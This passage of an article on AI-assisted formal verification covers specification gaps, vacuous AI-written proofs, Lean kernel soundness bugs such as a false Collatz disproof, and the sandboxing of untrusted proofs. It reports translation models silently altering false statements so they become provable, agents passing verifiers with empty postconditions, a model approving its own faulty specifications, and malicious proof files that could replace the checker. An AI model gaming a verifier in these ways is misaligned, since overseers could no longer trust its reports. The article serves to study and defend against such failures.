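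New code is easier to verify when there is something to compare it with. Anthropic's project also produced a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language. The team used Verus to prove that this interpreter follows the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Because Python has no precise written definition, the proof depended on a formal description of what CPython does, and that description could have been wrong. As a check, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences, which would number about 850, were known special cases.

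A new invoice service has no older version to compare it with, so the company would still have to supply the ownership rule.

### Finding bugs through failed proofs

A failed proof attempt can also reveal a bug. For example, the attempt on the original invoice-copying code turned up a 300-character invoice that overflows the buffer. According to OpenNET, Claude used failed proof attempts to find hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

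A failed proof doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. The model may not have found the right loop invariant, or the specification may be too strict. But if the attempt produces a specific input, anyone can run the real program on it and see what happens. Because one such example is enough to show a bug, Keles has more confidence in a reported bug than in a claim of verification. A proof covers every case, and it can mislead if any of its definitions is wrong.

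Bug-finding can therefore work even with a rough description of the program. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code product at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to describe the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in formal languages such as Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes, some for errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but note that it doesn't show the rest of the code is correct. The model wrote the description by reading the code, and it may have left out an error case or assumed that something could never happen, in which case a valid proof about the description would not apply to the program.

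Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, reduced this risk by testing. They had Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython functions in Lean, line by line, and compared each copy with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. The copies had to match C where it differs from ordinary mathematics. For example, one function counts the numbers in a range, and its Lean copy uses addition and subtraction that wrap around past 2⁶⁴, as C's do, because with ordinary whole numbers the proofs would have been about a slightly different function.

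The agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean, including 18,898 theorems and lemmas. A function counted as finished only when an agent that had not done the work approved it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, or 16% of CPython. The work also led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory when someone runs ordinary Python code.

*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Fredrik Dahlgren's team at Trail of Bits, a software auditing firm, combined proof with other methods to review part of Miden, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. Such a machine runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran correctly, which others can check without repeating the run. Miden has its own assembly language, and almost no tools existed for it. The team spent the six months before the review having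 AI agents build tools, including a static analyser, a Lean model of the machine and a decompiler, which turns assembly code back into something easier to read. The decompiler took the most work. It could not handle every procedure, because some don't declare how many inputs they take, so the team settled for correctly translating only part of the language.

The Lean model led to 95 machine-checked proofs, which cover a large part of Miden's core library. The team's tools also found a serious flaw in how the library handled hints. On machines of this kind, a hint is an answer supplied by the prover, who runs the program. The program then checks the answer, which often takes less computation than calculating it. To divide 7 by 2, for example, the prover can supply a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 1, and the program confirms that 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. It must also confirm that the remainder is smaller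 than 2. Without that second check, a dishonest prover could claim a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 3, since 2 × 2 + 3 is also 7. Miden's library failed to check one of the values that the prover supplied, and Dahlgren reports that a dishonest prover could have used this to forge digital signatures and steal money from account holders.

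## Where does the gap between specification and intent let flaws through?

A proof checker establishes that a program meets its specification, but it doesn't check whether the specification matches what people want. A program can therefore have a valid proof and still contain any flaw that the specification permits. The specification may require nothing or too little, or assume that there is no attacker. It may also omit a property that nobody thought to state, or stand in for a goal too vague to state exactly.

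### Postconditions that are missing or too weak

Suppose a company asks for a method that returns the largest number in a list, and an agent submits this in Dafny:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
{
    result := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this method, which has no postconditions (clauses that begin with `ensures`). Dafny therefore proves only that the method finishes and does nothing illegal, such as reading past the end of a list.

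In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the method does have a postcondition, but a very weak one:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int)
{
    result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
    ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
    result := 0;
}
```

A predicate is a named condition. This one has a reassuring name but requires only that the result is not negative, so the proof is valid even though the method returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. The condition would even reject the right answer for a list of negative numbers.

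A good specification of the maximum has two parts:

result is in nums, and for every *x* in nums, *x* ≤ result.

With only the first part, the method could return 3 for [5, 3, 7]. With only the second, it could return 1,000. A reader can easily confirm that each line of a specification is true of a maximum without noticing that a line is missing. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) discusses a reasonable-looking specification for a sorting function. It requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, and it limits how much work the function may do. The article warns that even a careful reading can miss subtle problems in such definitions.

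A misplaced bracket can be enough. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, examined a benchmark task that asks for the area of a triangle with side *a* and height *h*. The benchmark's own reference specification amounts to:

if *a* = 0, then (result = 0, and if *a* ≠ 0, then 2 × result / *a* = *h*).

The bracket should close after "result = 0". As it stands, the specification requires nothing unless *a* is 0. For a triangle with side 2 and height 3, it accepts an area of 999.

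### Preconditions that exclude the attacker

A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} guarantees Q only if P is true beforehand, so an author can avoid a difficult case by adding an assumption to P. Here is a specification for the invoice service, with the precondition after the word `requires`:

```dafny
method GetInvoice(caller: User, id: int) returns (text: string)
    requires Owner(id) == caller
    ensures text == Body(id)
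```

The method may assume that the caller owns the invoice, so an agent can prove it correct without writing an ownership check. This is reasonable if another verified part of the program calls `GetInvoice`, because verifying that part then requires a proof of ownership. But if requests come straight from the network, there is no such proof, and Alice can still send Bob's invoice number.

In the extreme case, no input satisfies the precondition, and the triple then holds for every program and every postcondition. Such preconditions can be hard to spot. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked an AI model to translate a deliberately false statement into Lean, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable. All the specially trained translation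 models in that test silently altered wrong statements in this way, and the models that were best at translating correct statements did it most.

Tests that check only outputs don't catch an impossible precondition. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification for a simple task: given a whole number *x*, return any larger number *y*. They kept the correct postcondition, *y* > *x*, but set the precondition to "false". The postcondition still accepted all six right answers in their test set and rejected all six wrong ones, even though the specification excluded every input. Nair and colleagues constructed this case themselves, so it doesn't show how often models make the mistake. *VerusEval* (2026), a benchmark for specifications of Rust programs, guards against the mistake by giving credit for rejecting a wrong answer only if the precondition admits the input.

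### A memory-safe service that shows anyone's invoice

A specification can also be strong and free of tricks and still omit the property that matters. Suppose the agent has repaired the injection and the overflow in the invoice service, and the company demands a proof of memory safety for the result:

```c
int get_invoice(struct db *db, struct request *req)
{
    char record[256];

    const char *row = db_fetch_by_id(db, req->invoice_id);
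    if (row == NULL)
        return send_error(req, 404);
    if (strlen(row) >= sizeof record)
        return send_error(req, 500);

    strcpy(record, row);
    return send_reply(req, record);
}
```

The new function `db_fetch_by_id` sends the invoice number to the database separately from the command. The proof has three main conditions:

| Operation | Condition to prove | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
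| `strlen(row)` | `row` points to a text that ends in a zero byte | `row` is not null, and `db_fetch_by_id` otherwise returns such a text |
| `strcpy(record, row)` | The text has at most 255 characters | The length check has rejected anything longer |
| `send_reply(req, record)` | `record` holds a text that ends in a zero byte | The copy has just put one there |

The proof is complete because all three conditions hold for every request, including one in which Alice asks for invoice 1042, which belongs to Bob. The database returns Bob's invoice, the text fits, and the service sends it to Alice. Neither the caller nor the owner appears in any of the conditions, so a more powerful prover would not find the flaw.

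The missing property is the ownership rule: if the service returns invoice *i* in answer to request *r*, then owner(*i*) = caller(*r*). Once the company adds it, the proof fails at `send_reply`, because nothing earlier in the function establishes who owns the invoice. The agent has to add code that compares the owner with the caller before the proof can succeed.

The ownership rule has a loophole of its own. A service that answers every request with an error never returns anyone's invoice, so it obeys the rule perfectly. The company therefore also needs the converse:

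if *r* asks for *i* and owner(*i*) = caller(*r*), then the service returns *i*.

The repaired function breaks this second rule because it returns error 500 when Alice's own invoice is longer than 255 characters. The company must either enlarge the buffer or add the exception to the specification.

Whether either rule is right depends on the business, not the code. If a purchasing cooperative ran the same code on the same database, and its members had agreed to see what everyone pays, Alice's access to Bob's invoice would not be a flaw.

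A company that keeps its invoices private must still decide who can read them, since a customer may be a firm with several employees who need access. Someone must also map owner(*i*) to a database column, and the table may have separate columns for who placed an order and who pays for it. If they choose the wrong column, the proof will still be valid, but the code will let the wrong people read the invoices.

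The rest of a program often contains clues about the intended rule. Engler, Chen and colleagues note in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* that the rules a system must obey are often undocumented, which is a major obstacle to finding errors. Their method infers what programmers believed from the code they wrote and looks for contradictions. If forty other functions in the service compare the owner with the caller before replying, a tool could report `get_invoice` as an exception even though nobody wrote the rule down. But if one agent wrote all forty-one functions and left out the comparison each time, the code would be consistent and the tool would find nothing.

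### Wishes that are too vague to formalise

Some requirements have no exact version. The company may want its support staff to open a customer's invoice only when they are helping that customer. No variable in the program records whether someone is helping, so an author might write this instead:

if a support worker opens invoice *i*, then owner(*i*) has an open support ticket.

An agent can implement this rule and prove that the service obeys it. But a curious worker could still open a ticket in a customer's name, and the rule would stop an honest worker from helping a customer who phones without a ticket. The proof covers only the ticket rule, a rough substitute for what the company wanted.

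Technical requirements can be vague too. Tolmach and Klaus use the example of a concurrent queue, a list that several parts of a program add to and take from at the same time. Before anyone can prove such a queue "correct", they must decide whether that means that it is memory-safe, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can hold up the others. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations can't be interrupted. Different answers lead to different theorems, and a person told only that the queue is "verified" can't tell which one was proved.

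### How many accepted proofs demand anything

*Verified but Vacuous*, by Vempaty and colleagues, which introduced the system VCG, also measured how often AI-written proofs have empty or missing specifications. A vacuous proof is a valid proof of a statement that constrains the program little or not at all. The study separates three questions that a single "verified" figure combines: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether the program's postcondition refers to the specification, and whether the specification captures the requirement.

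For the first two questions, the researchers reproduced a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025. A model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes a program in Dafny, repairs it until Dafny accepts it, and then translates it into Python. The researchers ran the pipeline ten times on each problem in three collections of programming exercises and sorted the accepted programs into levels. Every accepted program meets Level 1. Level 2 requires at least one postcondition, and Level 3 requires one that names a predicate or function defined in the specification.

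| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Level 1, share of attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2, share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 11% |
| Level 3, share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Passed the tests, share of attempts | 92.6% | 63.4% | 55.2% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. On LiveCodeBench, Dafny accepted 92% of the attempts, but only 55% gave the right answers on the tests. Reporting only the acceptance rate would have made the results look much better than they were.

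The cause is mostly how the pipeline works. Its example prompt shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements, which compare the method's output with known answers. When Dafny verifies the program, it assumes these comparisons succeed, and it checks them only when the program runs. The model copied that pattern. Because the pipeline did what its designers intended, Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people summarise such results, not the pipeline.

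They also warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs. A method that doubles a number can have the postcondition `result == 2 * x`, which is complete but fails Level 3 because it uses no named predicate. A postcondition using a predicate that is always true would pass. Dafny still proves that a program without a postcondition finishes and performs no illegal operations. The 94.7% is more informative, since those programs had no general statement about their output for Dafny to prove. All these results come from one model and one style of prompt, so other pipelines may do much better or worse.

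VCG is stricter and rejects any component that fails the Level 3 check. When the researchers first tried this check on their own system, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed it. With the check in place, they ran VCG on two sets of Rust problems and tested the fully verified programs against hidden tests. On one set, 124 of 1,080 failed (11.5%), and on the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%). Specifications that omit part of the task would produce such failures, but some may instead come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests, and the study doesn't separate the causes.

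A further check on the second set suggests that the specifications were worse than the programs. Of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed all of the benchmark's other checks, which compare the precondition with a reference and test the postcondition on right and wrong answers. A weak specification matters when an agent later edits the program, because the proof may still succeed after the edit has broken something.

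### How well models write specifications

*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that AI widens the gap between what a user means and what a program does, because models write code faster than people can review it and errors are harder to see in fluent code. It proposes that models translate the user's wishes into formal specifications, which tools can then enforce. The proposal depends on how faithfully models can make that translation.

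In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write Rocq specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. To test a specification, they filled in a known input and output and had a model try to prove that the specification accepts the pair. They tried this on an average of 756 right answers per problem and on ten wrong answers, which came from programs with small deliberate errors. A specification passed if the model could prove that it accepted every right answer and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one.

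The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28% of the problems, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed on 1.2%. Many specifications failed before any test because they were not valid Rocq. Of Gemini's 164 specifications, 128 compiled, 100 passed the first test and 46 passed all the tests.

These scores understate the quality of the specifications because they mostly reflect how hard the proofs were. Experts had spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing their own specifications for the same problems, but when Gemini tried to prove that those accept the right answers, it succeeded on only 30%. Gemini's own specifications scored almost as well. None of the six models is newer than late 2025.

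Newer models have less trouble with syntax. Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 Lean tasks in four set-ups. On the 189 tasks from one of their two sources, between 85% and 96% of the attempts produced a specification that Lean accepted as well-formed. The study doesn't show how many of those specifications were right. Of the 756 attempts at those tasks, 185 passed tests of their behaviour, but 357 ran into faults in the testing software, and most of the rest gave no clear result.

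In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications for programming-contest problems, and 527 of them compiled. Test cases showed that 191 of these (36%) disagreed with the problem statement. When asked to judge its own specifications, the model approved 49 of the 191 faulty ones, about a quarter, and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed the tests. Tolmach and Klaus cite a similar gap in mathematics, where 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

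The most worrying case for security is a model that writes the specification while looking at flawed code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with faulty C programs. Only about a quarter of them received a specification that was both well-formed and consistent with the requirement. Specifications that demanded too little were less common than ones in which the faulty code had misled the model. The researchers could not settle the status of 42% of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications, so that model may have done better than its score.

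In the invoice service, for example, a model that reads `get_invoice` might write the postcondition "the service returns the invoice with the requested number". This describes the code accurately, so the proof will succeed. But the specification now includes the flaw, so a later version that correctly refuses Alice's request would fail verification.

Agents also choose poorly when nobody tells them what to prove. Luu, in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a Rust program for the Zstd compression format under 26 instructions, some of which named a formal tool such as Lean 4 or Verus. He ran each instruction 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted the runs that passed every hidden test. No instruction did much better than the others, and runs with no special instruction did well above average. Agents told to use formal methods often produced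 genuine proofs, but mostly of irrelevant properties, in parts of the program that didn't contain the bugs.

### Bugs that no general-purpose detector notices

A fuzzer needs a way to tell that a run has gone wrong, called an oracle. The usual oracle is a crash, because a crash is bad in almost any program. According to a lecture at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, such an oracle can use only facts that are true of all programs, and most bugs don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls the bugs that don't cause crashes logic bugs, in which the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. An image library that decodes one pixel in the wrong colour has a logic bug, even if it runs to the end and never writes outside its buffers.

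Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that researchers tested four ways of finding such bugs with Claude Mythos 5. They collected 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite and an image library, and gave the model the code as it was before each repair. The model had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. The model succeeded if any input made the unrepaired and repaired versions behave differently. In half the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program should obey.

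| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of particular inputs and uses a solver to find which inputs lead to each execution path. In the trials with the rule, the model identified 13 bugs by reading the code for this method, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

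The informal proofs are the closest of the four to formal verification. With them, the model found fewer than half of the bugs when it had to work out the rule itself, and all of them when it was given the rule. It could evidently do the reasoning but lacked the specification. However, the experiment probably exaggerates how much a specification would help in practice, because the researchers supplied exactly the rule that the program broke, which told the model where to look. A real specification contains many rules, and a program satisfies most of them.

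Models are getting better at inferring unstated rules. When reviewing code without being given the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The bugs were public, so the models may have read about some of them in training. But the researchers also found previously undisclosed bugs, including some in macOS and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

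A rule inferred by a model is still a guess about what people want. The guess can be good when the rule follows from a published format or from how the rest of the code works. For the invoice service, a person would have to tell the model whether customers may see each other's invoices.

### Why narrow properties are still worth proving

The gap is much smaller for narrow, generic properties such as memory safety. Hardly anyone wants a program to write past the end of a buffer, so the rule against it rarely conflicts with intent. The rule is also the same for every program, so experts can define it once and examine the definition closely, and an agent writing a new service has no reason to change it. The 239 theorems about open-source libraries are all based on one statement, that the program exits normally.

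Such a proof also rules out a class of flaws, including ones nobody has imagined. For the invoice service, a proof of memory safety and a rule that keeps customers' text out of database commands would rule out two of the three original flaws without anyone having to describe the business.

Even so, a generic rule can fail to match what people want from it. Suppose the service reserves one large block of memory when it starts and divides it into slices, one for each logged-in customer. A write that runs past the end of Alice's slice lands in Bob's but stays inside the block, so a proof that every write stays inside the block doesn't rule it out. A rule against crashes can instead be too strict. It forbids a program from crashing when it detects a bad array position, but the owner may prefer a crash to letting an attacker continue.

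Specific properties also depend on generic ones. In C, an overflow anywhere in the service could overwrite the variable that records who is calling, replacing Alice's name with Bob's. The ownership check would then compare Bob's invoice with Bob's name, and the service would send the invoice to Alice. A proof that the service obeys the ownership rule therefore has to rule out such overflows.

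## What can go wrong in the checker and outside the proof?

Suppose the company has written the right rules for its invoice service, and an agent has supplied a proof that the code obeys them. The proof is about a mathematical description of the program, while Alice's request goes to a real machine. Several other things must be right before the proof tells the company anything about that machine. Together they form the trusted base:

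| Part | What has to be true | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts no proof of a false statement | The service breaks the ownership rule despite its "proof" |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code means | The compiled service skips the length check |
| Runtime and libraries | Routines for memory, files and text behave as described | A buffer is smaller than the proof assumes |
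| Operating system and processor | They behave as in the model | Another program changes the service's memory |
| Unproved code | It does what the proof assumes of it | The login page mistakes Alice for Bob |

A faulty checker can accept a false theorem. A fault anywhere else in the table leaves the theorem true, but the theorem describes a different system from the one running.

The method of proof affects what the trusted base contains. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about compiled libraries depend on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, but not on a compiler. A program written and proved in Lean depends on Lean's compiler and its runtime, the supporting code that handles tasks such as reserving memory and reading files.

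### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive searches have found no exception.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with AI help, that the conjecture is false. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the proof was wrong, and it passed because of two unrelated bugs, as Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

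The bug in the official kernel concerned data types defined in terms of other data types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler form before checking it. In some cases the translation dropped part of the definition that the kernel had not yet checked, so an author could put carefully chosen invalid content there and use it to prove "False", a statement that is never true. In Lean's logic, any statement can be proved from False, so the same method could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture, or that the invoice service is secure.

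Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but an older version failed to check a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression of that kind in the part the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version was about a week old. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix within an hour.

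Running two checkers, such as the official kernel and nanoda, helps because a false proof has to get past both. An honest mistake is very unlikely to do so, since it would have to trigger two different bugs by accident. But an author who is looking for a way through needs only one false proof that both checkers accept, and in July there was one. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a bug in each program, but that users must keep both up to date. Another checker, lean4lean, would not have helped. It had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had closely followed the official code for that part.

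Three days before the Collatz proof appeared, Lean's developers fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the Collatz proof, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes in the August release. At least five fixed soundness bugs. Two of these bugs, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof pass even the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors, unless the user also ran another checker. The developers published a second postmortem on 24 August, after a wider search for soundness bugs.

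### How much a kernel should contain

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) points out that set theory and simple type theory start from a few basic principles. Systems based on them let users construct recursive data types and functions by ordinary proof. He compares this work to breaking rocks, but a mistake in it can't cause a contradiction, because the kernel checks every step. Lean's kernel instead has built-in general rules for data types, and a programming mistake in those rules, such as the Collatz bug, can make the system unsound.

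Paulson also doubts that storing proofs is worthwhile. Lean records each proof as an object that other programs can recheck, which takes a lot of memory. He prefers an older design in which only a small protected part of the program can create theorems, so the system doesn't need to keep the proofs. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed; Nanoda had not caught this error either.

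The August search strengthens the case for independent checkers, because nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam found. It doesn't quite refute Paulson, since Selsam found those mistakes by looking for them, not because nanoda had rejected a false proof that the kernel accepted.

De Moura considers the Collatz bug an implementation mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. He also rejects a suggestion that Lean should restrict metaprogramming, which lets users write programs that construct definitions and proofs. Only such a program could trigger the bug, because Lean's ordinary front end catches the bad definition before it reaches the kernel. But even with that restriction, an attacker could bypass the front end, for instance by writing Lean's compiled proof files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad proofs by itself, in a separate process, which is possible because the proofs are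 stored.

That is a strong argument when the author is an untrusted model. In the design Paulson prefers, the author's code may run in the same process as the kernel, so safety also depends on the programming language keeping them apart. His case for a smaller kernel still holds, because less trusted code leaves fewer places for mistakes. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends that people who care most about soundness use smaller systems, such as HOL Light, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct.

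### Verified kernels

A proof checker is a program, so it can be verified too. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean began including a verified checker in October. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO.

The proof works by giving every Lean expression a meaning in set theory. Write [*e*] for the set that represents the expression *e*. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so the translation has to satisfy

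if con-leche accepts *e* as having type *t*, then [*e*] ∈ [*t*].

A proof of False would have to be a member of the set that represents False, which is empty, so con-leche can never accept one. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz proof without making checking slower. Con-leche needs about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads.

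The result assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean's logic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Mathematicians have long relied on similar assumptions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates standard set theory into the type theory Lean is based on, and translates a dialect of that type theory back into set theory with some additional axioms.

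Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce the risk from bugs in them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way to let a false proof past both checkers. A single command rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron.

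Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. The size of AI-written proofs is a more immediate problem. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura expects that the current way of running external checkers won't scale to the billion-line libraries people are proposing.

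### Checking a proof can run its author's code

Besides logical steps, a Lean file can contain programs that Lean runs while building the file, such as a tactic that searches for a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that building a malicious file without protection can compromise the user's computer, after which no further check can be trusted. The malicious code could, for example, replace the checker with a program that approves everything. The guidance classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

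For such cases it recommends a tool called comparator, which works in four steps:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file.
2. Comparator builds the author's proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.
3. The sandboxed process exports the finished proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, Lean's kernel rechecks the data, and comparator confirms that the proof is of the user's theorem.

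As in proof-carrying code, the person relying on the proof decides what it must establish. Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, lists what users must still trust, including the sandbox and the kernel. A user who also turns on nanoda, a second checker, needs only one of the two checkers to be right. A sandbox can't protect against a faulty kernel, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the Collatz bug could be exploited through comparator too.

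Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, proposes four questions about any Lean proof, especially an AI-written one, in Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of the specification gap. It looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Reading a formal statement can also take a lot of work. One Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. In October, OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state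 the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed it did.

Compiling the code can also be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

Lean code can compile even when its theorem is unproved. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which Lean accepts with a warning, or declare a convenient statement as a new axiom. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, and any beyond the three standard ones need an explanation.

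Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a self-audit of a website written by AI agents, which applied the four questions to the site's 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled with the latest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

### When the compiled program differs from the proved one

A Lean proof can run compiled code and accept the result. This speeds up large calculations, but the theorem then also depends on the compiler and runtime being correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a flaw that Ilunga's team at Trail of Bits found while testing a code-review method with GPT-5.6. For one extreme input to a function for cutting up text, the mathematical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original.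 Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and that contradiction allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The proof explicitly relied on compiled code, as its list of axioms showed, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. But the mismatch could also have affected a program whose proof used only the standard axioms, because that proof would be about the function's mathematical definition, while customers would be using the compiled version.

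A test of lean-zip turned up a bug in Lean's runtime. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, together with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems is:

for every *x* smaller than 1 GB, decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation, so that they would not discourage the search, and had a Claude agent attack the code. The agent ran sixteen fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105 million runs, and found no memory error in the proved code. It did find a buffer overflow in the runtime that affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The runtime added a fixed amount to the requested size of an array, and for an enormous request the sum wrapped round to a small number. The program then got a tiny buffer and wrote far more into it.

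The agent also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which read sizes from a file and tried to reserve that much memory without checking them. The archive reader had no proofs, and the theorem about compression didn't apply because it covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, while an attacker can send any file.

Earlier studies of verified software found a similar pattern. kirancodes compares the result with tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. In 2011, researchers tested it with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and found bugs in its unproved front end but none in the proved optimisation steps.

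*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several machines. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols, although they had spent months looking there. Eleven were in the shim, a layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

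Some of the shim bugs could crash a server or lose data. In one system, a client could write text that the server would read as additional commands, like the SQL injection in the invoice service. The proved code handled those commands correctly, but the client was not entitled to send them in that form. Most of the bugs were at the boundary between proved and unproved code, so the researchers built tests for that boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testing is still worthwhile after a proof, and the list of assumptions is a good guide to where to test.

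### Timing and speculative execution

A proof can also miss a leak because the hardware model leaves out the behaviour that causes it. Most models describe the values in memory and registers but not how long each instruction takes.

Suppose the invoice service identifies Alice by a secret code of 16 bytes. It compares the code in each request with the right one, byte by byte, and stops at the first difference. One can prove that the service accepts only the right code. Guessing the whole code could take 256¹⁶ attempts, about 3 × 10³⁸. But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to fail than one with a wrong first byte. Someone who can measure this difference in time can find the bytes one at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts if the measurements are perfect.

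The usual repair is to compare all 16 bytes every time. To prove that this works, one adds to the model a record of what an observer might learn from timing, such as which way each branch goes and which memory addresses the program uses. The requirement is then a rule about pairs of runs:

for any two runs that differ only in their secrets, the records are the same.

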